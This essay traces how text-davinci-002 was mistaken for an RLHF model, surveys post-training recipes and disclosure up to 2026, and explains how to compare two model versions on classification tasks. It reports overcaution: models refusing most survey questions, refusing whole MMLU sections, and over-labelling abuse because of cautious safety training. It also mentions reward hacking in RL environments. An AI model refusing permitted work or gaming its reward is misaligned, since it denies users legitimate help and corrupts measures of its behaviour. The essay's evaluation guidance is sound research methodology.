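In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its API. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called RLHF the core technique behind them. In a footnote, OpenAI said that the models in the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data but with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication. The footnote didn't identify the versions or explain the difference. Most readers assumed that the instruction-following models in the API, including text-davinci-002, were RLHF models.

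*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, originally had a title ending with "due to RLHF". The post found that text-davinci-002's output was far less varied than that of the base model, davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Other wordings changed which number text-davinci-002 preferred, but usually not how strongly.

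The author also checked whether the replies lacked variety only because the sampling temperature was too low. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Raising it to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies became nonsense before they became usefully varied. When the author rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, it often returned to the same final sentence. Some prompts avoided the problem. For example, asking the model to imitate a Python interpreter produced much more evenly distributed random numbers.

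RLHF was a plausible explanation for the model concentrating probability on a few answers, but SFT can have the same effect if it runs long enough, so it was impossible to tell from this behaviour which method had been used.

*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022, corrected the author's earlier assumption that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, after several credible sources had said it was not. Over several months, the author had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. The author could no longer remember how the assumption had come to be treated as fact, admitted that the model's behaviour had made it more convincing, and apologised for helping to spread it.

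The observations were still valid, but the explanation had to change. The correction didn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because the author knew of similar behaviour in models that had actually been trained with it. The author now concluded that at least one other method could produce the same effect.

### OpenAI's model index

OpenAI's page "Model index for researchers" listed the training methods for several of its models. It listed FeedME for text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models. OpenAI defined FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. For text-davinci-003, released in late November 2022, the index listed PPO with a reward model. Scale AI drew the same distinction from the index and called text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model.

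| Model | Starting point | Chat training according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | none (base model) |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | none (base model for code and text) |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5, exact starting point unclear | PPO with a reward model |

The index also showed that text-davinci-002 had a different base model from text-davinci-001. Outsiders could not have known this earlier, and the name GPT-3.5 had not been public. Anyone who had compared davinci with text-davinci-002 to measure the effect of "RLHF" had been wrong about the training method and had also missed a change of base model.

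OpenAI described text-davinci-003 only as an improvement on text-davinci-002, which leaves open whether PPO started from text-davinci-002 or from a separate SFT model. OpenAI also warned that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so models listed in the index under the same method might have had different training data. Differences between text-davinci-002, a FeedME model, and text-davinci-003, a PPO model, are therefore not necessarily the effect of replacing FeedME with PPO.

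### Who wrote the top-rated answers

FeedME is SFT, but part of its training data came from other models. In the discussion of the correction, one commenter reported asking Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's January announcement, which models had written the top-rated answers. Leike replied that the answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. It might have used RLHF, SFT on human answers alone, or an earlier round of FeedME.

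If RLHF models wrote many of the answers, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits through SFT, as a student model does in distillation. The original title would then have been partly right, because RLHF would have caused the repetitive answers in the earlier models and FeedME would have copied them into text-davinci-002. No public evidence settles this. In the record for text-davinci-002, the algorithm is "stated" and the training of the models that wrote its data is "unknown".

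The episode came up again in 2025, when a critic accused OpenAI of lying, or at least of seriously misleading readers, for about ten months of 2022, and challenged others to name anyone who had read OpenAI's documents correctly before the index appeared. The reply was that the documents were easy to misread, but that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the RLHF model from the InstructGPT paper. Individual OpenAI researchers had cleared the matter up, though the company had done little.

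The footnote supports the reply, since OpenAI disclosed that the method was different. It also supports part of the complaint, because "slightly different" is a poor description of a method that leaves out the reinforcement learning in RLHF. Either way, a careful reader in mid-2022 should have graded the algorithm "unknown" and cited the footnote as the reason.

### How recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

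When a developer doesn't say how it trained a version, the usual practice of the time gives some indication of what it probably did. This was a fairly good guide in 2022 but has become much worse. Lambert and Timbers (2026) traced the published recipes model by model in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* and judged that they had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it.

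| Model | Date | Stages after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, then several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on selected answers, final RL |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | six specialists trained with RL, SFT on their answers, one mixed round of GRPO |
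| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialists, on-policy distillation into one model |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | three specialist RL runs, SFT on their answers, final RL |

At first, developers kept the InstructGPT stages and repeated them. For Llama 2, Meta ran several rounds with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For Llama 3, it dropped PPO, used the reward model only to select answers for SFT, and did the preference training with DPO. Llama 2 is therefore an RLHF model even in the narrow sense, while Llama 3 is one only in the broad sense.

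Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, added RLVR as a third stage after SFT and DPO. Lambert reports that it used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs for DPO and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. He associates DPO with a large increase in chattiness, and RLVR with core skills such as mathematics. Wordier answers to a labelling request would therefore more likely come from a change in DPO, and better reasoning from a change in RLVR.

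DeepSeek made reinforcement learning on reasoning problems the main part of R1's training. It also trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model without SFT. R1-Zero is the clearest exception to the rule that RL starts from an SFT model.

In 2026, several developers began to train separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, code and agent work, and then merge them. Lambert and Timbers give two main reasons. Mixing all these areas in one RL run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, and separate teams can train specialists in parallel. The developers merge the specialists through a new step, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which each kind of request has its own specialist as the teacher. How such a model labels film reviews may depend largely on which specialist covered such requests. If the developer retrains that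 specialist for the next version, the labels could change even if the published recipe stays the same.

Not every developer has adopted the multi-teacher method. Microsoft merged the specialists behind MAI-Thinking-1 through SFT on their answers, and Moonshot reported SFT followed by joint RL on text and images for Kimi K2.5. Experts' summaries of the same recipe can also differ. In June 2026, Lambert and Timbers presented GLM-5 as a series of RL stages with "cross-stage distillation" and used it to show that the multi-teacher method was not yet universal, but in the November edition of his book, Lambert counts GLM-5 among the models that use the method. If a technical report exists, copying the stages from it is safer than relying on someone else's name for them.

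The published training recipes are mostly for open-weight models. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and their developers haven't released the full details. A user can reasonably infer that a commercial chat model from 2026 had some SFT and some reinforcement learning. It is much harder to guess the order, the algorithm and how much of the reward came from human preferences.

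### What developers disclose now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, nearly all about tests. For the initial training, Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The section on training covers the method used after that in one sentence, which mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" meant to make the model an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should behave. The section does not name any algorithm or give the order of the stages.

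Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that it engages workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. This suggests that human preferences played a part, but the remark is about Anthropic's models in general, so the entry for Fable 5.1 is "inferred". Anthropic's review of the training data includes a section on reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task properly) in "RL environments". That is strong evidence of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much of the reward came from people, other models or automatic checks.

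According to the card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, which block some requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. If the two models classify the same texts differently, the cause must be the safeguards, the settings or chance, not training.

Safeguards can also change after a release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to the biology safeguards of the earlier Fable 5, intended to reduce false alarms. Requests to classify the same biology abstracts might therefore have been blocked more often before the update than after it, even without new training. Fable 5.2 has since succeeded 5.1, so anything taken from the 5.1 card counts only as "inferred" for 5.2.

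Journalists have found no more than this. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, size, training data and training methods of the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as undisclosed.

OpenAI's fullest recent description of its chat training is still its 2025 outline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Readers can only infer from it how later versions, such as GPT-5.2 Instant, were trained. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model to combine the "training stacks" of Codex and GPT-5. Users can learn from this that the training changed, but not which stages or data were different.

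The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (the project's website gives 41). Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use the models after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture.

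Changes in scoring may explain part of the fall. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it made several of them stricter. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%.

A company's total score doesn't reliably show whether its training recipe is public, because the index also covers topics such as monitoring and user data. DeepSeek scored only 32, yet Lambert considers its account of R1 the clearest published recipe for a reasoning model. Alibaba, which also releases its weights, scored 26. A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing how it trained the model.

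The most complete records come from fully open projects. For Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, Lambert and Timbers could list the stages of initial training, followed by separate branches for a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model, each trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR. Even the origin of Olmo 3's preference pairs is public. The table below gives the six entries for an old commercial model, a recent one and the fully open Tülu 3.

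| Entry | text-davinci-002 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | code-davinci-002 (stated) | unknown | Llama 3.1 (stated) |
| Source of SFT answers | people and earlier models (stated); training of those models unknown | unknown | mainly other models, including GPT-4o (stated) |
| Source of reward | no reward model; human ratings selected the answers (stated) | human preferences (inferred); other sources unknown | preference pairs, then automatic checks (stated) |
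| Algorithm | SFT (stated) | some form of RL (inferred) | SFT, DPO and RLVR (stated) |
| Order of stages | unknown | unknown | SFT, DPO, RLVR (stated) |
| Later updates | unknown | none to the weights (inferred from Anthropic's general policy) | none in a downloaded copy |

If Fable 5.1 and its successor disagree about 150 of 1,000 film reviews, a user can report that the two versions differ and describe how. But because so much about their training is unknown, the user has no basis for saying that "more RLHF" made the newer one harsher. If two saved stages of Tülu 3 disagreed in the same way, the user would at least know what had changed in training between them.

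## Building a classification test for two versions

Many things besides training can change a label, including how a request reaches the model, the wording of the prompt, the solved examples and the rule for reading the label from the answer. A test of two versions should keep these the same for both, or vary them on purpose and report each result separately.

### Fixing the version and the route

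The test should specify each version's exact snapshot identifier and query both versions by the same route, normally the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

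Testing through a website instead of the API could even reverse a comparison. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% against 93.9%). The cause is unclear. Adding copies of the companies' hidden system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) hardly narrowed the accuracy gap between API and website. Companies don't reveal exactly which checkpoint their websites use, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. Whatever the cause, labels collected earlier from a website are not comparable with labels collected now from an API.

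The tester should also set the system prompt, temperature and reasoning effort explicitly, because the defaults may differ between versions. The tester should send requests to the two versions at about the same time, each in a new conversation.

Finally, each version should label the whole collection at least twice, to show how many labels change by chance. Chen and colleagues did this with opinion questions from US surveys. They found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June 2023 versions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

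### A test set with every label

The test texts need labels the tester trusts, usually from people, and every label needs enough texts. If 3% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 30 hateful posts. If one version found ten more of them than the other, a third of the total, its overall accuracy would be only one point higher. It is better to collect, say, 200 posts for each label. Rare labels are then more common in the test than in real use, so an estimate of accuracy in real use has to weight each label's result by its share in real use.

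Human labels are not always a firm standard. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) tested three recent models on sentences that people had sorted into factual, mixed and writer's opinion. The models matched the most common human label on between 62.7% and 71.1% of the sentences. They did fairly well on factual sentences and differed widely on the other two kinds. If the raters split three to two on a sentence, choosing the minority label counts as an error, but of a different sort from calling a rave review negative. Keeping the raters' individual votes lets the tester look at such texts separately.

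### The GPT-4 prime number dispute

The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers began with a test set that had only one correct label. In the first version of their paper, in July 2023, Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. A model that tested whether each number was prime and a model that always answered "prime" would both have scored close to 100% on this set.

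For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers to the test and concluded from the results that GPT-4's usual answer had flipped from "prime" to "composite".

Suppose a model answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number. On 500 primes and 500 composites, it would produce these results:

| Correct label | Model answers "prime" | Model answers "composite" | Share right |
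|---|---|---|---|
| Prime (500) | 488 | 12 | 97.6% |
| Composite (500) | 488 | 12 | 2.4% |

The counts form a confusion matrix, a table with the correct labels in the rows and the model's labels in the columns. The model is right on 488 primes and 12 composites, so its accuracy is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares in the last column, (97.6% + 2.4%) / 2 = 50%. It equals ordinary accuracy here because the two rows have the same total.

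A model that answers "composite" 97.6% of the time would also score 50%. If each model's exceptions were spread randomly across the numbers, the two models would disagree on about 95% of the numbers while having the same accuracy.

The revised paper's figures, 84% for March and 51% for June, come from a balanced set of this kind. The June figure is about what a model would score if it nearly always answered "composite". The March figure is harder to interpret because so many of the composites were easy to spot.

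The two sides still explain the change differently. In *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter version for a 2023 workshop, Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute it partly to GPT-4 having become less responsive to requests for step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version worked through four steps and answered correctly, while the June version wrote only "No". The average length of GPT-4's answers to the original 500 questions fell from 821 characters to 4.

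Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version left out the steps, but they doubted that the steps had helped the March version reach its answers. In one March answer, GPT-4 listed every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor of 19997, then asserted that none of them divides it. They would have accepted a written remainder for each division as clear evidence of reasoning. They acknowledged a grey area between running a procedure and imitating one.

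A second task in the revised paper favours Chen and colleagues' explanation. The model had to count the "happy numbers" in a range (numbers that reach 1 if one keeps replacing them with the sum of their squared digits). The March version of GPT-4 got 27.0% right without step-by-step reasoning and 83.6% with it. The June version got 32.0% and 35.2%, and usually answered that the range contained exactly one. The steps evidently helped the March version on this task. The June version tended to skip them even when the prompt asked for them, so the result doesn't prove that it had lost the ability.

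The disagreement is about whether the March version was really testing for primes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which training change caused the flip, and Chen and colleagues called the company's updates "opaque". New SFT examples, a new reward model or a change in how the two were combined could each have caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that one version might have seen more questions about primes during fine-tuning and another more about composites.

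### Measuring label preference

Label preference is a model's tendency to give one label more often than the texts warrant. Always answering "prime" is an extreme form. Milder forms are common and harder to notice because they can raise accuracy on one collection of texts and lower it on another.

A simple measure is the number of texts the model gave a label, divided by the number people gave it. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) applied this ratio to 500 Bengali social media posts. On average, the models gave the topic "other" to 357 posts and people gave it to 291, a ratio of 1.22. The ratio was 0.25 for sarcasm and 0.20 for hateful content. These ratios compare only totals, and it takes a confusion matrix to show whether the models and people marked the same posts. A ratio of 0.25 means that the models found at most a quarter of the sarcastic posts, and fewer if some of the posts they marked were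 not sarcastic.

If one label dominates the test data, ordinary accuracy can hide a model's strong bias towards that label. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, people labelled 2,033 of 2,974 online comments as not hate speech, 187 as unclear and 754 as hate speech. A model that always answered "not hate speech" would have an accuracy of 68.4%. Its balanced accuracy would be (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33.3%, no better than choosing among the three labels at random.

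There is some evidence that training affects label preference. In *RBCorr* (2026), all the models leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-or-no questions, and instruction-tuned versions generally spread their answers more evenly than the base versions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the instruction-tuned models Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few texts as abusive, while the RLHF-trained models Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. The researchers attributed the under-labelling to training data with few abusive examples and the over-labelling to cautious safety training. Both patterns held across several datasets and prompts. But the models came from different developers and had different base models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

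### Prompts and solved examples

Testing with a single prompt can favour one of the versions. People who have used a model for months have usually adjusted their wording until it worked, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such adjustments can stop working when the model's behaviour changes. If the only prompt in a test was refined on the older version, the newer version is at a disadvantage.

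To avoid this, the tester can write five or so prompts before seeing either version's labels and use all of them with both versions. Some should reverse the order of the labels ("negative or positive" as well as "positive or negative"). If the newer version is harsher on film reviews under all five prompts, the change is probably general, but if it is harsher under only one, the finding applies only to that wording.

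The tester should run every prompt both zero-shot and few-shot, with the same solved examples for both versions. The balance of answers in those examples affects the results. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) had a language model mark a fixed set of answers as acceptable or not, and changed only the share of "Yes" and "No" among the examples in the prompt. Mostly "Yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the answers by 26.8 points on one test and 15.6 on another, without bringing the marks closer to human raters' marks. Mostly "No" examples had no comparable effect. Results varied more from one draw of examples to the next than between any two balances.

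The remedy is to use the same number of examples for each label, repeat the run with at least four different draws of examples, and report the average and spread along with the zero-shot result. Comparing zero-shot and few-shot runs can also help explain a difference between versions. For example, if the newer version is four points less accurate zero-shot but the gap disappears with two examples per label, it probably interpreted the labels or formatted them differently by default, and was no worse at judging the texts.

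### Written answers and first-token probabilities

The tester also has to decide whether to take each label from the written answer or from the probabilities of the label tokens at the start of the answer.

A label's probability can be spread over several tokens. For example, the label "positive" can begin with the token "positive" or "Positive". *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* recommends adding the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same label, then scaling the totals so that they sum to 1. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that some researchers treat the space before a label as a separate token, while others treat it as part of the label's token. A model that reasons before answering doesn't start with its label, so *System1-Arena* (2026) read the label probabilities of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models after the reasoning message.

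Token probabilities have the advantage of giving each text a score as well as a label. For instance, a tester can call a review negative only if "negative" gets a probability above 0.7, although how far to trust that number depends on calibration.

Comparing the probabilities of the labels at the first token can mislead, because a chat model may not begin its answer with a label. If the model is about to write "This review is mostly negative", its most probable first token is "This". A tester who compares "positive" with "negative" at that point is comparing two words the model was unlikely to write there, and the more probable one may not be the label that ends the sentence.

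Chat training can make this problem worse by concentrating probability on a single first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the chat-trained version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. The base version spread its probability more widely. If a chat model's most likely first token is not a label, all the labels together may have only the remaining 0.005.

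Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods gave different answers in six chat models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the answers differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat. On survey questions about public issues, the rate reached 66.2%, partly because the written answer was often a refusal. Larger models had lower rates. On MMLU, the rate for the 70B version of Llama 2 was 13.2%.

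Later experiments found the same problem in other models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a chat model's most probable first token was any of the option letters, right or wrong. They then repeated the test with prefilling, where the model continues a reply that already begins with words like "my answer is:". The table gives the share of MMLU questions with a valid first token.

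| Chat model | Without prefilling | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |

A model that begins with "The" may still go on to name the option with the highest probability, so these figures are not rates of disagreement. When Cappelletti and colleagues looked only at the option letters, Llama-3.1-8B got 63.1% of the questions right even without prefilling. The probabilities contained useful information about the answer but were a poor guide to the text a user would have seen. The differences between models matter more for a comparison of versions. If one version behaves like Qwen-2 and the other like Phi-4, the same method measures something close to the answer the model would actually give in one and something more hypothetical in the other.

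In a more direct recent comparison, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (*Agree to Disagree?*, 2025) found that probabilities and generated text conflicted in 20.2% of cases. This is weaker evidence about chat models because the task was to use the right pronoun for a person and the models appear to be mostly base versions.

The choice of method also affects how stable the labels are. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of reading answers from ten open-weight chat and reasoning models, which had to predict how individual people had answered political surveys. One way, restricted choice, makes the model write a short structured answer limited to the listed options. On three election surveys, switching from first-token probabilities to restricted choice raised macro F1 by 0.15 to 0.24. On a fourth survey, about social change, it made no clear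 difference.

Ahnert and colleagues then reversed the order of the options and replaced their names with letters. For the largest models, agreement across these changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for restricted choice and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own answer. Predicting a stranger's vote is harder than labelling a film review, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary classification. But *Look at the Text* (2024) had already found that, on multiple-choice questions, written answers were more robust than first-token probabilities wherever the two disagreed.

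A tester comparing two deployed versions often cannot get token probabilities, so written answers are the best main measure. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 and several reasoning models did not offer this. Token probabilities are a useful second measure if both versions provide them and both usually start their answers with a label.

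Written answers also need a careful rule for extracting the model's choice. When Wang, Ma and colleagues searched answers to the survey questions for the option's text, they identified the model's choice correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 99% when they used a small model they had trained for the task. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that, with reasoning models, different extraction rules can produce different answers from the same output, and that some extract an option from the reasoning instead of the final answer.

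The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a similar problem with prime numbers. It tended to write "No" first, then reason its way to the conclusion that the number was prime. A rule that uses the first word marks this answer wrong, while one that uses the last sentence marks it right. The June version usually reasoned before answering, so some of GPT-3.5's rise from 7.4% to 86.8% may reflect this change in order. To catch this, the tester can read about a hundred answers from each version and compare their conclusions with what the rule extracted.

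### Unreadable answers and refusals

Some outputs contain no usable label. An answer is unreadable if the reading rule extracts no label or more than one. It is a refusal if the model declines to label the text, often because of its safety training. The tester should count the two separately for each version, since a better reading rule may recover the label from an unreadable answer but not from a refusal.

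Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code only and submitted its output directly to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, but the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed these marks, the scores were 52% and 70%, so the newer version was better. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version used the brackets but capitalised the answer.

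Refusals can change just as much. On the opinion survey, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. The method used to read answers can also hide refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero, but its first-token probabilities still produced an option for each question. Restricted choice also hides refusals, because a model that can write only "positive" or "negative" cannot refuse. If the main test uses restricted choice, a smaller run with free answers will show how often each version would have declined.

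Unreadable answers are often rare, but they can still affect a comparison because two versions often differ by only a few points. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports no readable option in 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice answers, and up to 4.2% for a single model, and counts these answers as wrong. A share of 4.2% could by itself produce a three-point difference in accuracy.

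How the tester counts missing labels can decide which version looks better. Suppose version A labels all 1,000 texts and gets 840 right, while version B refuses 50 and gets 817 of the other 950 right. If refusals count as errors, B scores 81.7% and is behind A's 84.0%. If they are left out, B scores 86.0% and is ahead, but this overstates B's accuracy if it refused the difficult texts. If A got 815 of the same 950 texts right, or 85.8%, the two versions are practically equal on the texts both labelled and differ mainly in B's refusals. The results should include all three comparisons.

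### Comparing the versions text by text

Suppose now that both versions have labelled all 1,000 texts, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 60 |
| A wrong | 90 | 70 |

Version A is right on 780 + 60 = 840 texts, or 84%, and version B on 780 + 90 = 870, or 87%. To judge whether the three-point difference could be due to chance, the tester needs only the 150 texts on which exactly one version was right. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these texts would be like a coin toss, and each version would be right on about 75. B was right on 90. The standard deviation for 150 coin tosses is 6.1, so B's count is 2.45 standard deviations above 75.

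McNemar's test turns this idea into a formula, in which b is the number of texts that only A got right and c the number that only B got right:

statistic = (b − c)<sup>2</sup> / (b + c) = (60 − 90)<sup>2</sup> / (60 + 90) = 900 / 150 = 6.0

This is the square of 2.45. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally accurate, is about 0.014. Researchers use slightly different forms of the test. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which here gives 5.6 and a p-value of 0.018. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which is the safest choice when the versions differ on only a few texts.

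An unpaired test doesn't use the table. It compares 84% of one sample of 1,000 with 87% of another and gives a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. It is weaker because it allows for the possibility that B received easier texts, which can't have happened here because both versions labelled the same texts.

Pairing helps most when the versions tend to misclassify the same texts. If their errors were independent, accuracies of 84% and 87% would leave about 248 texts on which only one version was right. A lead of 30 texts would then give a statistic of 900 / 248 = 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.06, as in the unpaired test. The actual number is 150 because the versions share many of their successes and failures, and a lead of 30 is stronger evidence of a difference among 150 texts than among 248. Two versions of one product are often similar, so the gain from pairing can be large.

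The tester should report the 95% confidence interval for B's advantage, about 0.6 to 5.4 points, with the p-value, because a small p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. The p-value also depends on the size of the test set. With 200 texts in the same proportions, 12 would favour A and 18 would favour B, so the statistic would be only 1.2 and the p-value about 0.27, although the accuracies would still be 84% and 87%. Labelling the 200 texts five times would not solve this, because repeated labels don't add new texts. It is better to combine the runs into one label per text before applying the test.

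Running many comparisons creates a different problem, because some will give small p-values by chance. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared two classifiers on 546 patient descriptions, of which 51 favoured one classifier and 22 the other, giving a p-value of 0.001. Since this was one of four planned comparisons, a standard adjustment (Holm's method) raised it to 0.004, which is still small. A tester who runs five prompts, each zero-shot and few-shot, makes ten comparisons. If the smallest p-value were 0.014, the same adjustment would raise it to 0.14. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this increase.

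A small difference in accuracy can also hide many changed labels. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, while 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version therefore corrected some earlier mistakes and made new ones. In the example with 1,000 texts, if there are only two possible labels, versions A and B disagree on exactly the 150 texts that only one of them got wrong. With three or more labels, they may also disagree on some of the 70 that both got wrong.

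McNemar's formula can also test for a change in label preference, without correct labels. Suppose that in 110 of the 150 disagreements, A called the review positive and B called it negative, and that the other 40 are the reverse. The statistic is (110 − 40)<sup>2</sup> / 150 = 32.7, and the p-value is far below 0.001. Version B is only three points more accurate than A, but it is clearly more likely to call a review negative.

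## Accuracy of the supervised and RLHF versions of GPT-3.5

The best-known pair of deployed versions for comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RLHF is text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first with FeedME, a form of SFT, and the second with RLHF, using PPO. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) tested both on nine language tasks, using 21 datasets. It also tested the base models davinci and code-davinci-002, the earlier FeedME model text-davinci-001, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had optimised for chat. OpenAI has since retired these models, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the study still illustrates what comparing versions can and can't show.

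For each dataset, the researchers chose three prompts and ran each with zero, one and three solved examples. The table gives the average accuracy over the three prompts, in per cent, ± the standard deviation across them.

| Dataset | 002, zero-shot | 003, zero-shot | 002, three-shot | 003, three-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m (inference) | 52.6 ± 6.6 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 70.3 ± 5.5 | 72.1 ± 5.7 |
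| MNLI-mm (inference) | 49.9 ± 6.4 | 64.6 ± 0.3 | 61.8 ± 11.1 | 73.7 ± 3.4 |
| SNLI (inference) | 47.4 ± 8.2 | 67.2 ± 3.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 | 72.2 ± 2.4 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 63.0 ± 5.7 | 81.0 ± 0.7 | 80.3 ± 1.2 | 83.0 ± 1.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 72.7 ± 2.6 | 70.2 ± 4.5 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 68.5 ± 10.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.0 ± 1.3 | 91.5 ± 1.1 | 87.3 ± 0.6 | 85.7 ± 3.6 |
| Laptop reviews | 86.4 ± 0.1 | 83.8 ± 0.3 | 85.4 ± 0.4 | 85.9 ± 0.1 |

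In the inference tasks, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase tasks, it predicts whether two questions (QQP) or two sentences (MRPC) mean the same thing. In the laptop review task, it classifies the sentiment towards one feature, such as the screen.

### What solved examples changed

Without examples, text-davinci-003 led text-davinci-002 by 12 points on MNLI-m, 20 on SNLI and 18 on QQP. With three examples, it led by 2 points on MNLI-m and 3 on QQP, and the two versions were level on SNLI. The gap narrowed almost entirely because text-davinci-002 improved, rising from 47.4% to 72.4% on SNLI.

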